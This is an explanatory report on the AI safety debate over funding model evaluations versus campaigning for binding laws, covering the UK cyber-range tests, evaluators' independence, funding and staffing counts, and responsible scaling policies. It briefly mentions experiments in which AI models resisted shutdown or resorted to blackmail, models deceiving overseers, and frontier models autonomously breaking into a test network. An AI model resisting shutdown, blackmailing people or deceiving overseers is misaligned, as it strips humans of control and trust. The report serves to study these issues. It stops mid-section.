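# Funding AI Evaluations or Campaigning for Binding Rules: The Opportunity-Cost Debate in the AI Safety Community

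## What are evaluations, and what are they being weighed against?

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, including human extinction. Since 2023, many of its researchers, donors and campaigners have put their effort into evaluations (or "evals"), which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Most of these tests look for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Other people in the field work on advocacy. They brief lawmakers, lobby, run public campaigns, protest and spend money on elections to get binding rules adopted, meaning laws or treaties that AI developers must obey or face penalties.

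Both kinds of work need donors and skilled people, who are scarce. Some in the community argue that the money and people devoted to evaluations would do more good in campaigns for binding laws. Others answer that nobody can write, pass or enforce such laws without evaluations.

### One test from start to finish

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, published the results of a test called Zero Energy. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a cyber range, a mock computer network for practising attacks. The institute built the range with the US security company SpecterOps and did not deliberately include a way in, because it wanted to learn whether a model could find its own way through a network that competent people had tried to secure.

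The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model starts on a machine connected to the network but has no login for it. Its task is to recover the password hash of the administrator account in the research part of the network (a hash is the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password). The testers give the model this objective without further guidance, and count a run as solved when the model has the hash.

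OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Other tests give partial credit. The Last Ones, an earlier UK AISI range, is a 32-step attack that the institute thinks would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and scores a model by how many it reaches. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps; the next best model averaged 16. Partial credit lets testers see a model improving before it succeeds. Testers had no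 such warning on Zero Energy, where one OpenAI model never succeeded and the next succeeded in every completed run.

The Zero Energy results measure ability under favourable conditions. UK AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and the testers had disabled one of Windows' standard protections for technical reasons. The testers also intended the models to break into the network's outward-facing machines first, but a mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected internal servers directly. But Help Net Security notes that a bigger budget or a human steering the model could have improved the results.

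Anyone can read the result. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published advice alongside it, telling organisations to revisit their risk assessments. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, and OpenAI launched the model in the middle of that month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The public could therefore use the model, with its safeguards on, about two weeks before it could read the findings.

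### Who runs the tests

In this report, an evaluator is an organisation outside the AI developer that runs such tests. Three evaluators come up often in the debate.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US nonprofit that began in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. Donations pay for nearly all of its work. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and UK AISI, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and now refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's head, had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, within limits. The companies do give METR access to models and large amounts of free use. OpenAI,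 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have taken part in its pilot risk assessments.

Apollo Research started in London in mid-2023, with a focus on AI systems that deceive the people overseeing them. One of its first funders was Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, according to *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, a hostile source written by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI. The same source says that AI companies decide whether evaluators get access, when, and under what confidentiality terms. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it would leave its charitable sponsor and become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

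UK AISI is different because taxpayers fund it. It dates from November 2023 and is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department. Although it is part of the government, it has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). In September 2026 the White House asked the leading US developers to hold back new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. UK AISI regained access after 17 days.

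All three evaluators therefore get access by invitation, and a company that dislikes a finding can offer less access next time. This doesn't prove that any evaluator has softened a report, but it is why critics keep questioning their independence.

### How testing is meant to reduce risk

A theory of change is an organisation's account of the steps that lead from its work to the result it wants. Apollo Research published the most detailed one, *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, in 2023. It covers several kinds of audit, including audits of a company's security and governance, and describes three ways that testing models could lead to the result Apollo wants.

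Evaluations can reduce risk directly. Evaluators find a model that has dangerous abilities or pursues goals its makers did not intend, and someone then withholds "affordances", Apollo's term for the opportunities a system has to affect the world, such as internet access or public release. Catching some dangerous models lowers the risk even if the tests miss others.

Good evaluations can also help safety research by letting researchers see a safety technique fail in the laboratory, change it and test again, as engineers normally do. Without them, a developer might unknowingly release a misaligned model and get no second try.

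The remaining route is political. A convincing demonstration, say of a model with superhuman hacking skills, could persuade developers, policymakers and the public that the danger is real, and lead them to propose mandatory safety measures or a slowdown. Apollo lists lobbying for good regulation among the useful things an outside auditor can do, but concedes that an auditing business has an incentive to favor more regulation whether or not the regulation is good.

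Apollo then lists what must be true for this to work. Regulations must require external, independent audits, because companies that choose their own auditors will tend towards the cheapest and most lenient. Regulations must also require action when an evaluation finds something worrying, since Apollo writes that there is little point in auditing if findings lead to no intervention. Other conditions are technical. For example, abilities must not jump so suddenly that a model fools every test at once, and developers must not train their models to pass. If the assumptions fail, Apollo says, it is unclear that auditing is a "good marginal investment of talent and time", at least without a large change of strategy.

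In Apollo's account, tests help to bring about regulation, and they also need regulation to matter. This isn't circular, because voluntary tests could supply the evidence that gets a law passed, and the law could then make later tests matter. But somebody has to turn the evidence into law, and most of the dispute is about who does that and whether enough people are doing it.

METR's account relies less on regulation. It wants to discover and publish evidence about what AI systems can do, what risks follow and how well safeguards work, so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes. METR says things could go wrong because decision-makers fail to see the danger coming, or because some of them see it but cannot coordinate to avert it. Early warnings address the first problem. For the second, METR offers something more modest, which is ways to verify what developers are doing to reduce risk.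 Verification would help parties who already want an agreement, but it would not persuade them to want one.

UK AISI aims to influence developers directly and to inform policy at home and abroad. It has been careful not to sound like a regulator. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it said it was not seeking to mandate requirements, only to contribute expertise to standards that industry would help write. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee, which said that AI abilities could come to advance faster than anyone's capacity to control them, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham responded by seeking an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. An evaluator inside government can skip much of the persuading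 that Apollo's political route requires, but ministers still decide how to respond.

### What advocates ask for

Advocates of binding rules want different kinds of law. Disclosure laws are among the mildest, requiring developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode, a youth-founded US group, co-sponsored one such law, California's SB 53, in 2025. Licensing laws go further by requiring developers to get permission before building or releasing the most powerful systems. The Center for AI Policy in Washington drafted a model bill of this kind in 2024. Liability laws make developers pay for damage their products cause, and the Center for Humane Technology has proposed treating AI as a product for that purpose.

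The strictest proposal is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. ControlAI campaigns for one, mainly by briefing lawmakers on the risk of extinction and the policies it thinks would prevent it.

The role of evaluations depends on the kind of rule. A disclosure law can require a company to publish its test results, and a licensing body would need some way to decide who gets a licence. Testing each new model is less obviously useful to someone who wants no superintelligence built at all. But PauseAI, a protest movement that wants a global halt to the development of ever more powerful models, also wants the law to require standardised evaluations. PauseAI's *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* proposes stopping development when evaluations show that the danger zone is near.

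### Opportunity cost, with a million dollars

The opportunity cost of spending money or time on something is the value of the best alternative given up. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a testing group. The grant takes money from a campaign for binding rules only if the donor would otherwise have funded the campaign. If her second choice was malaria nets, the campaigners have lost nothing. If there was a one-in-five chance that she would have given them the money, their expected loss is $200,000, not $1 million.

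The same arithmetic matters to people who want to change her mind. If they talk her out of the testing grant but not into the campaign, she may spend the million on malaria nets instead.

Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar or the next worker, as opposed to the average so far. Zero Energy may have been worth the money spent on it, but a donor could infer little from that about what another million would buy. The next million might pay for a harder test, or it might go unspent because the group cannot find engineers. Barnes has said that fundraising does limit METR's hiring to some degree, especially given what AI companies now pay. She said this while asking for donations, which is a reason for some caution but not for dismissing the claim. Marginal value matters for campaigns too, since a second lobbyist talking to the same senator adds less than the first did.

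Finally, resources differ in how fungible they are, meaning how easily they can move from one use to another. The AI safety community can barely redirect UK AISI's budget. If the government closed the institute, the money would go back to the state rather than to ControlAI. A foundation can move its unrestricted dollars more freely, though US tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do. People fall somewhere in between. A researcher at UK AISI could resign and join a campaign, but some of their value would be lost because building mock networks and persuading legislators take different skills.

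### Three comparisons that people run together

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One, the opportunity-cost question itself, is whether the next dollar or worker does more good in evaluations or in advocacy. That is a question for donors and people choosing jobs.

A broader question is how to divide funding between advocacy and safety research of all kinds, including evaluations, attempts to make models safe, and attempts to understand their inner workings. Even if the community spends far too much on research as a whole, it does not follow that evaluations are the part to cut. They might be the last thing to cut, because their results reach ministers in a way that most technical papers do not. Evaluation organisations also spend money on other research. Apollo studies the inner workings of models, and METR has run a randomised trial on whether AI helps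 experienced programmers.

The comparison between voluntary company policies and law concerns what should constrain developers, not who should get grants. It gets confused with the other comparisons because METR helped devise the responsible scaling policy, a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous abilities found in its models. The ControlAI adviser's essay argues that evaluations draw effort away from work on regulation, which is a claim about allocation. It also objects that METR presented its scaling policies as a step for companies to take voluntarily rather than a design for policymakers, which is a claim about self-regulation. The two claims need separate evidence. A broken company promise is evidence against relying on promises, but it doesn't show that money spent on the tests was wasted, because a law could require the same tests and attach penalties to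 the results.

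## What is the argument that evaluations cost the community binding rules?

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* is the fullest statement of the argument that evaluations have kept the AI safety community from getting the laws it needs. The ControlAI adviser who wrote it had posted it by March 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the community argues. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* names him as Gabriel Alfour. The essay builds on a theory he set out on 21 February 2026 in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*.

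Alfour has a clear stake in the outcome. According to ControlAI's profile of him, he designed the Direct Institutional Plan, the group's programme of briefings for lawmakers, and helped Andrea Miotti found the group. He also co-founded Torchbearer Community, which prepares people to raise AI safety with politicians. He discloses his role as an adviser and recommends ControlAI as one place to send the money. His stake is a reason to check his comparison of the two kinds of work closely, but it doesn't make the comparison wrong.

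### The five premises

Alfour makes three complaints. He thinks the evaluators' theory of change is broken, that evaluations relieve companies of the burden of proof, and that evaluators are not independent. To get from there to the conclusion that money and people should move, he needs five premises:

1. Testing a model reduces risk only if a law makes somebody act on the result.
2. No such law exists.
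3. Evaluations take money and people that would otherwise go into getting such a law passed.
4. The position evaluators occupy weakens the case for the law.
5. The same money and people would do more good in advocacy.

He takes the first two from Apollo's own conditions for auditing to work: the law must require outside audits, and it must require action on worrying results. He replies that no such laws exist. As far as he knew, no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model. He concludes that until governments ban dangerous abilities, the evaluators' work "is not worth much". By his reasoning, the same tests could become valuable after such a ban.

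A commenter who posts as GenericModel replied that AI laws do exist, citing the EU AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, among others. Another commenter said that the code of practice under the EU law already requires outside evaluations. The disagreement was partly about which laws count. Laws that require companies to publish a safety plan or admit outside testers are AI laws, but Alfour's premise concerns laws that make a company stop or change course when a test goes badly.

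He gives the least support for his claim that evaluations divert attention and money from regulation. He says they "crowd out effort" on it, but he offers no figures and names no donor who would have funded a campaign instead.

Alfour argues at much greater length that evaluators weaken the case for law. The argument starts from the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, in which leading experts and company heads warned of extinction from AI. The experts disagree widely about how likely extinction is, when the dangerous systems will arrive and how to make them safe. Alfour thinks society should be cautious when people who cannot agree on the basic facts still warn that everyone might die. Alfour would require any company that wants to continue to prove beyond doubt that its research will not kill everyone.

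He argues that evaluators start from the opposite assumption, that a company may carry on until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. This matters because a test can show that a model has an ability but can rarely show that it lacks one. UK AISI says that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to designate any system "safe". So when testers find nothing, the company carries on even though nobody has shown that the model is safe.

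Alfour also thinks that policymakers take the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that the matter isn't urgent. His Google searches of their websites for the word "extinction" found no results for UK AISI, two for METR and one for Apollo. This measure is crude because it misses phrases such as "global catastrophe", which appears in METR's mission statement and covers extinction. The counts show that evaluators seldom use the plainest word for the danger, but not why, or whether any lawmaker felt reassured.

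A commenter who thought the essay overstated its case described another way evaluations could do harm. He suggested that people like them because reporting facts seems cooperative and offends nobody. But a busy official who hears from an evaluator that a model can't yet cause some catastrophe may become more complacent, and may later wish someone had pushed harder. The commenter suggested that sharing information selectively, to raise concern, might be more cooperative, though he conceded that this kind of reasoning was not a solid basis for decisions. Alfour could not easily adopt the suggestion, because his own argument depends on telling people plainly what one believes.

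To support the last premise, Alfour suggests that donors and staff turn to ControlAI, found their own groups to inform lawmakers, or join PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that also campaigns against building superintelligence. His evidence that such work succeeds is mostly in the earlier essay.

### The Spectre

Alfour's Spectre essay argues that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, yet AI policy groups act as if the hard part were persuading them. He says the groups worry about respectability and about the Overton window, the range of ideas the public will accept as reasonable. Alfour divides the work into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. He finds persuasion the easiest step because lawmakers already want everyone to stay alive. He reports that in little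 more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers and 112 of them backed its campaign.

Alfour thinks few people take the direct approach because of "the Spectre", his name for a process that keeps producing alternatives to saying plainly that superintelligence risks extinction and that governments should prevent it. An investor who fears extinction can put money into Anthropic. An engineer can join a company's safety team or, if the conflict of interest bothers him, an evaluator. A policy specialist can join a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to lawmakers, and a philanthropist can fund nearly all of these. Alfour attributes the process to fear, a taste for overly clever plans, enthusiasm for building advanced AI and the self-interest of people with ties to AI companies, rather than to a conspiracy.

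The theory offers a motive for the alleged diversion, and Alfour adds some testimony. He says that while he was raising money for ControlAI, people often asked him why he didn't fund or do a less problematic project instead. This suggests at least some potential backers weighed ControlAI against other safety work. But he doesn't say who they were, how much money was at stake, or whether the other projects were evaluations.

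Alfour's theory also weakens the case for his conclusion. If the community does keep producing respectable alternatives to plain speech, then METR's donors and engineers would still have the same fears and friendships if it closed tomorrow, and the theory predicts that many of them would move to the next respectable project. The stronger the Spectre is, the less of the evaluators' money would reach campaigners. To free that money for advocacy, Alfour would have to change what donors want as well as discredit what they now fund.

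The theory is also hard to test, because a good objection to it can look like another symptom of the Spectre. Alfour writes that each alternative is intellectually defensible and that the Spectre doesn't feel like avoidance to the people doing it. He expects readers to object that his results come only from Britain, or that signing a statement isn't the same as passing a law. He calls these fair questions, then tells readers to consider why they thought of them first.

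The pattern he describes has more ordinary explanations than people hiding from the truth. One commenter argued that a good physicist should probably study how models work inside, an economist should study AI's effects on the economy, and people who speak well should talk to politicians. Another found the arguments for extinction risk fairly convincing but could not get enthusiastic about a ban, because enforcing one might require government control over computing, which he also feared.

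Part of Alfour's complaint is about honesty rather than opportunity cost. He told critics that many people consider it dishonest for someone who works in AI policy and believes AI may cause extinction not to make that abundantly clear. If he is right, evaluators who hold that belief should state it, which they could do while continuing to test and without any change in funding.

### Which conclusions need which premises

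Alfour says that evaluations should receive no further attention or investment, and considers it "plausible" that the whole project should stop. Readers can accept much weaker conclusions, which depend on fewer premises.

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Advocacy deserves more money | Another dollar does more good in advocacy than in at least one thing that donors now fund, which need not be evaluations |
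| A donor choosing between the two should pick advocacy | The next dollar does more good in advocacy than in evaluations (premise 5) |
| Evaluations have cost the community binding rules | Evaluations took resources that campaigners would have used to win laws (premise 3, plus a claim about what campaigns can achieve), or evaluators weakened the case for law (premise 4) |
| Evaluations should stop | The good that all the tests do is smaller than the harm evaluators cause (premise 4) plus the good that the freed resources would do elsewhere (premises 3 and 5) |

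Someone could think evaluations are excellent and still believe that advocacy deserves more money. A donor might judge that a second lobbyist in Washington is a better use of money than a twentieth interpretability researcher.

Whether a donor should fund evaluations or advocacy depends on how much good each would do with the same money. Showing that evaluations achieve nothing without law is not enough to favor campaigns, because campaigns may also achieve nothing, in which case the donor should fund neither. And even if evaluations are useful, a campaign may do more good.

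Stopping evaluations altogether is a much larger step than forgoing the next one. A donor who funds ten testing projects may have good reason to move the least promising one's grant to a campaign, even if the most promising one is still the best thing she funds. To justify ending all ten, Alfour would have to show that even the best project does less good than the harm it causes plus the good its money would do elsewhere.

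UK AISI is an even harder case because closing it would free little or no money for campaigners. The case for closing it would therefore rest almost entirely on the claim that evaluators make binding laws less likely, with some support from the claim that their tests are useless.

Two of Alfour's premises are in tension. He says that tests matter only when a law requires action on the results, but also that evaluators hurt the campaign for such laws by making policymakers feel that the situation is under control. If evaluators can hurt the campaign before any law exists, they can presumably also help it, for example by publishing an alarming result. Alfour can resolve this by arguing that evaluators have calmed policymakers more than they have alarmed them, but he would need evidence for that, not just the general point that tests need laws behind them.

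An article from the Torchbearer Community, a group that Alfour helped to found, repeats his complaints about missing laws, dependence on companies and the burden of proof, but does not adopt his strong conclusion. It calls evaluations "imperfect but necessary", because much of what the public knows about deceptive behaviour and biological risks comes from evaluators who got access to models and published what they found. The writer hopes that evaluations can also support useful regulation in future. The article is the work of an individual member and does not state the group's official position.

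### Objections to the form of the argument

GenericModel, the commenter who had listed existing AI laws, complained that Alfour had not tried to describe evaluators' reasons in terms they would accept, and thought the essay would have been more convincing if he had. The complaint is fair on at least one important point, since Alfour never explains why frightening demonstrations would fail to help bring about a ban. He quotes Apollo's hope that such demonstrations would lead people to propose regulation, but uses it to show that evaluators depend on somebody else banning dangerous systems.

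Other sceptics have addressed the point directly. The forum post *What's the deal with evals*, whose writer wondered why funders seemed so "enchanted" with evaluations, reconstructed the case that good measurement lets people show policymakers that a warning sign is real instead of relying on impressions. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, offers a rebuttal, which Alfour's essay does not. She argues that no scientific result can replace advocacy, because people know too little about frontier AI for the implications of findings to be obvious, so findings have to come with recommendations and means of enforcement. She recorded her side of an interview about evaluations in March 2025 and released it the following February as *Low effort podcast #3*. Her argument leaves room for tests that campaigners use, so it makes a weaker claim than Alfour's.

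GenericModel also objected to guilt by association. Alfour had listed evaluators' staff who used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and had mentioned that the head of safety at the US government's AI institute once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. GenericModel replied that expertise is scarce, that financial regulators also hire from the industry they police, and that critics should point to specific decisions. Alfour answered that organisations hide their bad decisions, so outsiders have to use weaker evidence such as social ties. Such ties can be evidence of bias, but knowing where someone used to work does little to show whether an evaluator softened a particular finding, and even less to show whether a donor's money would otherwise have gone to a campaign.

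In the comments under the Spectre essay, a critic argued that Alfour was accusing people who work at evaluators of something like moral corruption, and that to justify this he would need to show that his own methods clearly work better. Alfour replied that the essay wasn't an impact report. He said its point was that experts had wrongly told ControlAI that politicians could not hear about extinction and superintelligence. The signatures support that narrower point, since the statement lawmakers signed mentions both, but they don't show that a dollar spent collecting signatures does more than a dollar spent on testing. Alfour would need to make that comparison to support another claim in the essay, that donors should not fund the alternatives "because they don't work".

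Some people deny that funders have to choose between evaluations and binding rules. One commenter could not see how evaluations take anything away from new laws, since testing, like other technical work, has its effect when combined with laws or other incentives. If a donor has enough money to fund both, a grant to METR takes no money from campaigners. This argument is weaker when money is short. It also applies less well to people's time than to money, because an engineer who spends a year building tests can't spend that year briefing lawmakers. Even a very rich foundation may have only a few staff to find and check new grants.

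Money withdrawn from evaluations would not necessarily go to advocacy either. Alfour's own list of distractions includes company safety teams, interpretability and cautious think tanks, and donors might have funded any of these instead. An engineer who likes technical problems may find research at a company a more natural alternative than lobbying.

One commenter agreed with the thrust of Alfour's essay and thought that the community should have changed course years earlier. But he called it almost unassailable that the money given to METR, Apollo and similar groups would have done more at Palisade Research, a nonprofit known for experiments in which AI models resisted being shut down. Alfour himself says that when ControlAI needs technical evidence, it now tends to cite Palisade's shutdown report or Anthropic's finding that models would resort to blackmail. A shutdown experiment is also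 a structured test of what a model tends to do, so the commenter was asking donors to pay for tests that would alarm more people. His proposal included no money for lobbyists.

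## How are money and people divided, and did evaluations draw them away from campaigning?

To check Alfour's claim that evaluations crowd out work on regulation, we would need to know how much money and how many people each kind of work has, and whether evaluations drew either away from campaigning. The figures are patchy and come from different years, and few separate evaluations from other research, or campaigning from other policy work.

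### What evaluators have

METR reported an operating budget of about $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala Digital's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*. This is a third-party profile, so it is a weaker source than METR's own accounts. It lists METR's largest grant of 2024 at more than $4.5 million, over half of the next year's budget, so METR can depend heavily on a single donor. One of the 2024 donors was the Alignment Research Center, which METR had left the year before, and some of its donation may have been money already intended for the team.

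METR lists 25 technical and seven operations staff on its website, besides its leaders, policy staff and advisers. METR's budget does not include the free use of models that AI companies give it.

The best figure for Apollo Research comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy in Washington and counted jobs across the field in 2025. He credited Apollo with the equivalent of 20 full-time research posts. If Apollo now raises money from investors as a for-profit company, that money would probably never have gone to a lobbying group. The same is true of the taxes that fund UK AISI.

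Much larger grants have gone to Epoch AI, a research group that builds difficult benchmarks and tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists five grants from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, totalling about $34.6 million. The October 2026 grant alone was $22.7 million. But Epoch is not an evaluator in the sense used here, and $2.7 million of the money funded a public tracker of data centres. A critic arguing that donors favour evaluations could count all of these grants or none of them, and the choice would change the total by about four times METR's budget.

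Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in AI safety, may have given little directly to METR, the evaluator at the centre of the argument. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its supporters, although it ends the list by thanking "many others".

### What campaigners have

A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, urged donors to move their gifts from research nonprofits to lobbying groups. The author reported that the AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, which the author called the biggest lobbying group on the safety side, spent $310,000.

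Those figures compare a whole industry with one organisation. The industry total covers lobbying on anything to do with AI, including chip exports, and some of that has little to do with safety laws. The $310,000 is what one group spent on lobbying, which is only part of its budget and of what all safety groups spent. It would therefore be misleading to compare it with METR's $8.2 million and conclude that evaluations get 26 times as much. The industry's money was never available to evaluators or campaigners for safety laws. It shows how strong the opposition is, which matters to a donor who wants to know what another lobbyist could achieve, but it doesn't show that evaluations drew money away from campaigning.

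The essay's figures on grants are more relevant to the question. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, secured more than $30 million from several funders in a year. MATS, a fellowship that trains safety researchers, got nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving. Neither sum was specifically for evaluations, so the figures are evidence that donors prefer research in general to lobbying.

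The author also went through 158 grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025 for work on advanced AI and found only three that seemed to be for policy. A commenter replied that there were more, and named five recipients of over $1 million each: the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, Global Shield, the Center for a New American Security, the research group GovAI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The author conceded that searching the list for the word "policy" was not a robust method. But the author had mainly been looking for 501(c)(4) groups, US nonprofits that may lobby without limit, and thought all five examples were 501(c)(3) charities, which may do only limited lobbying.

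The original claim about policy grants was wrong, but the narrower claim that Coefficient Giving has made very few grants to groups that can lobby freely still seems to hold. The author found one such grant, of $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024. Even the corrected list does not measure campaigning, since it mixes a grant for advocacy with grants for journalism and governance research.

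Advocates have received some large gifts. According to the same essay, Anthropic seeded one bipartisan US advocacy group with $20 million, more than twice METR's reported budget for 2025. METR takes no money from AI companies, so that gift could not have gone to METR instead.

The essay also says that AI safety as a whole is in one sense not short of money, and that grantmakers already struggle to spend what they have. This counts against the idea that evaluations crowded out campaigning. A commenter added that nearly all the advocacy charities he had in mind were short of money, and blamed big funders' dislike of campaigns about extinction. When campaigns lack money while funders have some left over, the cause is more likely to be the funders' reluctance, based on their own reasons and legal limits, than competition from METR.

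### Green-Lowe's count of people

Green-Lowe mainly examined the balance between research and advocacy in US AI governance, the study and practice of controlling AI through laws, policies and institutions. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate, and concluded that the community should move as many academic researchers as it could into advocacy. He had a stake in this conclusion, because most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund his advocacy group and he expected its ten staff to need new jobs soon.

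He started with the organisations he knew from three years of work in the field and read their websites, with some help from LinkedIn. He sorted people by job title, counting a "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as research and a "government relations associate" or "communications director" as advocacy. He split managers between the two according to what their staff did, and support staff in proportion to each organisation's work. He made what he called a snap judgment about whether each person worked on AI governance.

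Green-Lowe said he did not publish the list because some organisations prefer not to look like AI safety groups and a row over names would distract from his argument. He said he would consider showing it to people with a good reason to see it. Readers therefore can't check the borderline cases, many of which arise from job titles. For example, a think tank analyst who regularly briefs Senate staff is counted as a researcher. Green-Lowe tried to allow for this by assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a professional.

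He also left out several organisations. The last three rows of this table add them back to his figures one at a time.

| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's main count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With his allowance for researchers' part-time advocacy | about 180 | about 65 | 2.8 |
| Adding his own group's ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
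| Adding Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Adding 64 research posts at GovAI, Apollo and the Center on Long-Term Risk | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

The bottom row is unfair to his opponents because it counts British and other European researchers but leaves out European advocates, such as ControlAI's staff in London. Still, researchers outnumber advocates by well over two to one in every version.

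None of this compares evaluations with advocacy. Green-Lowe excluded people who work on technical alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). He also excluded government employees, which removes UK AISI, and groups based in Britain, which removes Apollo. Without the list, nobody can tell whether his 202.5 researchers include METR's staff. His complaint was mostly about abstract policy research that doesn't comment on any particular law. A reader could fully accept that complaint and move people from think tanks to lobbying without moving any evaluators.

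By a rough count, the nonprofits METR and Apollo are together about as big as the entire US advocacy workforce. METR lists 32 technical and operations staff and Apollo has 20 researchers, which makes 52 people, compared with about 56 advocates in the United States. The figures date from different years and leave out smaller evaluators and campaigners in other countries, so they give only a rough idea of scale. But if even a quarter of those 52 people would otherwise have campaigned, US advocacy would have had almost a quarter more staff.

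### How company policies gave evaluations a purpose

Those who believe evaluations drew money and people away from campaigning usually start in 2023, when Holden Karnofsky worked with METR to devise the responsible scaling policy (RSP). He recounts this history in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, with its policy as his main job. A commenter on the post complained that he stood to become very rich through his marriage when Anthropic went public.

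These policies centred on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution if a test shows that a model has a stated ability. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it won't release the model until it has strong defences against users who try to trick the model into helping. If the company can't build the defences in time, it delays the release or stops training more powerful models. The plan needed good evaluations to find out whether a model had the ability.

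Karnofsky gives three goals for the policies. He wanted companies to work harder on safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards. He also wanted to try out practices that lawmakers could later require, and he hoped to build agreement about which abilities were dangerous and what to do about them. He says a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal. METR's first post on such policies suggested an escape clause for a company whose rivals were rushing ahead.

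The plan also let people who wanted to slow AI down work on the conditions for a pause instead of asking politicians for an immediate one. In October 2023 Karnofsky argued that far more people could agree to pause under certain conditions than to pause at once, and that a broader consensus would make good regulation easier to get.

Anthropic adopted its first policy on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy sorted models into safety levels and committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell short of what a model's level required. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then developed their own frameworks. By February 2025, METR's policy team was working on the thresholds that should trigger extra security, according to a talk by its director (Painter, 2025, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments”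 for Extreme Security*).

In 2023, a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi Mowshowitz collected this and similar exchanges in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on, although the policy had always allowed the company to revise it.

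Anthropic released version 3 of the policy on 24 February 2026, presenting it as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). The new version removed the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's main justification, which is that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

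Karnofsky adds that the next safety levels would have required defences against hackers working for governments. He saw no way to build those in time without stopping development, possibly for years. Anthropic now promises to publish a plan for improving its safeguards, along with risk reports in which it must compare its precautions with its competitors'.

He also admits that the people who made the original plan expected too much of evaluations. They had imagined that a model would cross a clear line, early enough for companies to stop in time and late enough for others to believe the warning. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological or chemical misuse was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

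### Did the plan take most of the talent?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in a comment on Karnofsky's post that the community had made a very expensive mistake. He had favoured direct regulation from the start, and the nonprofit behind LessWrong raises money from some of the same donors as the evaluators.

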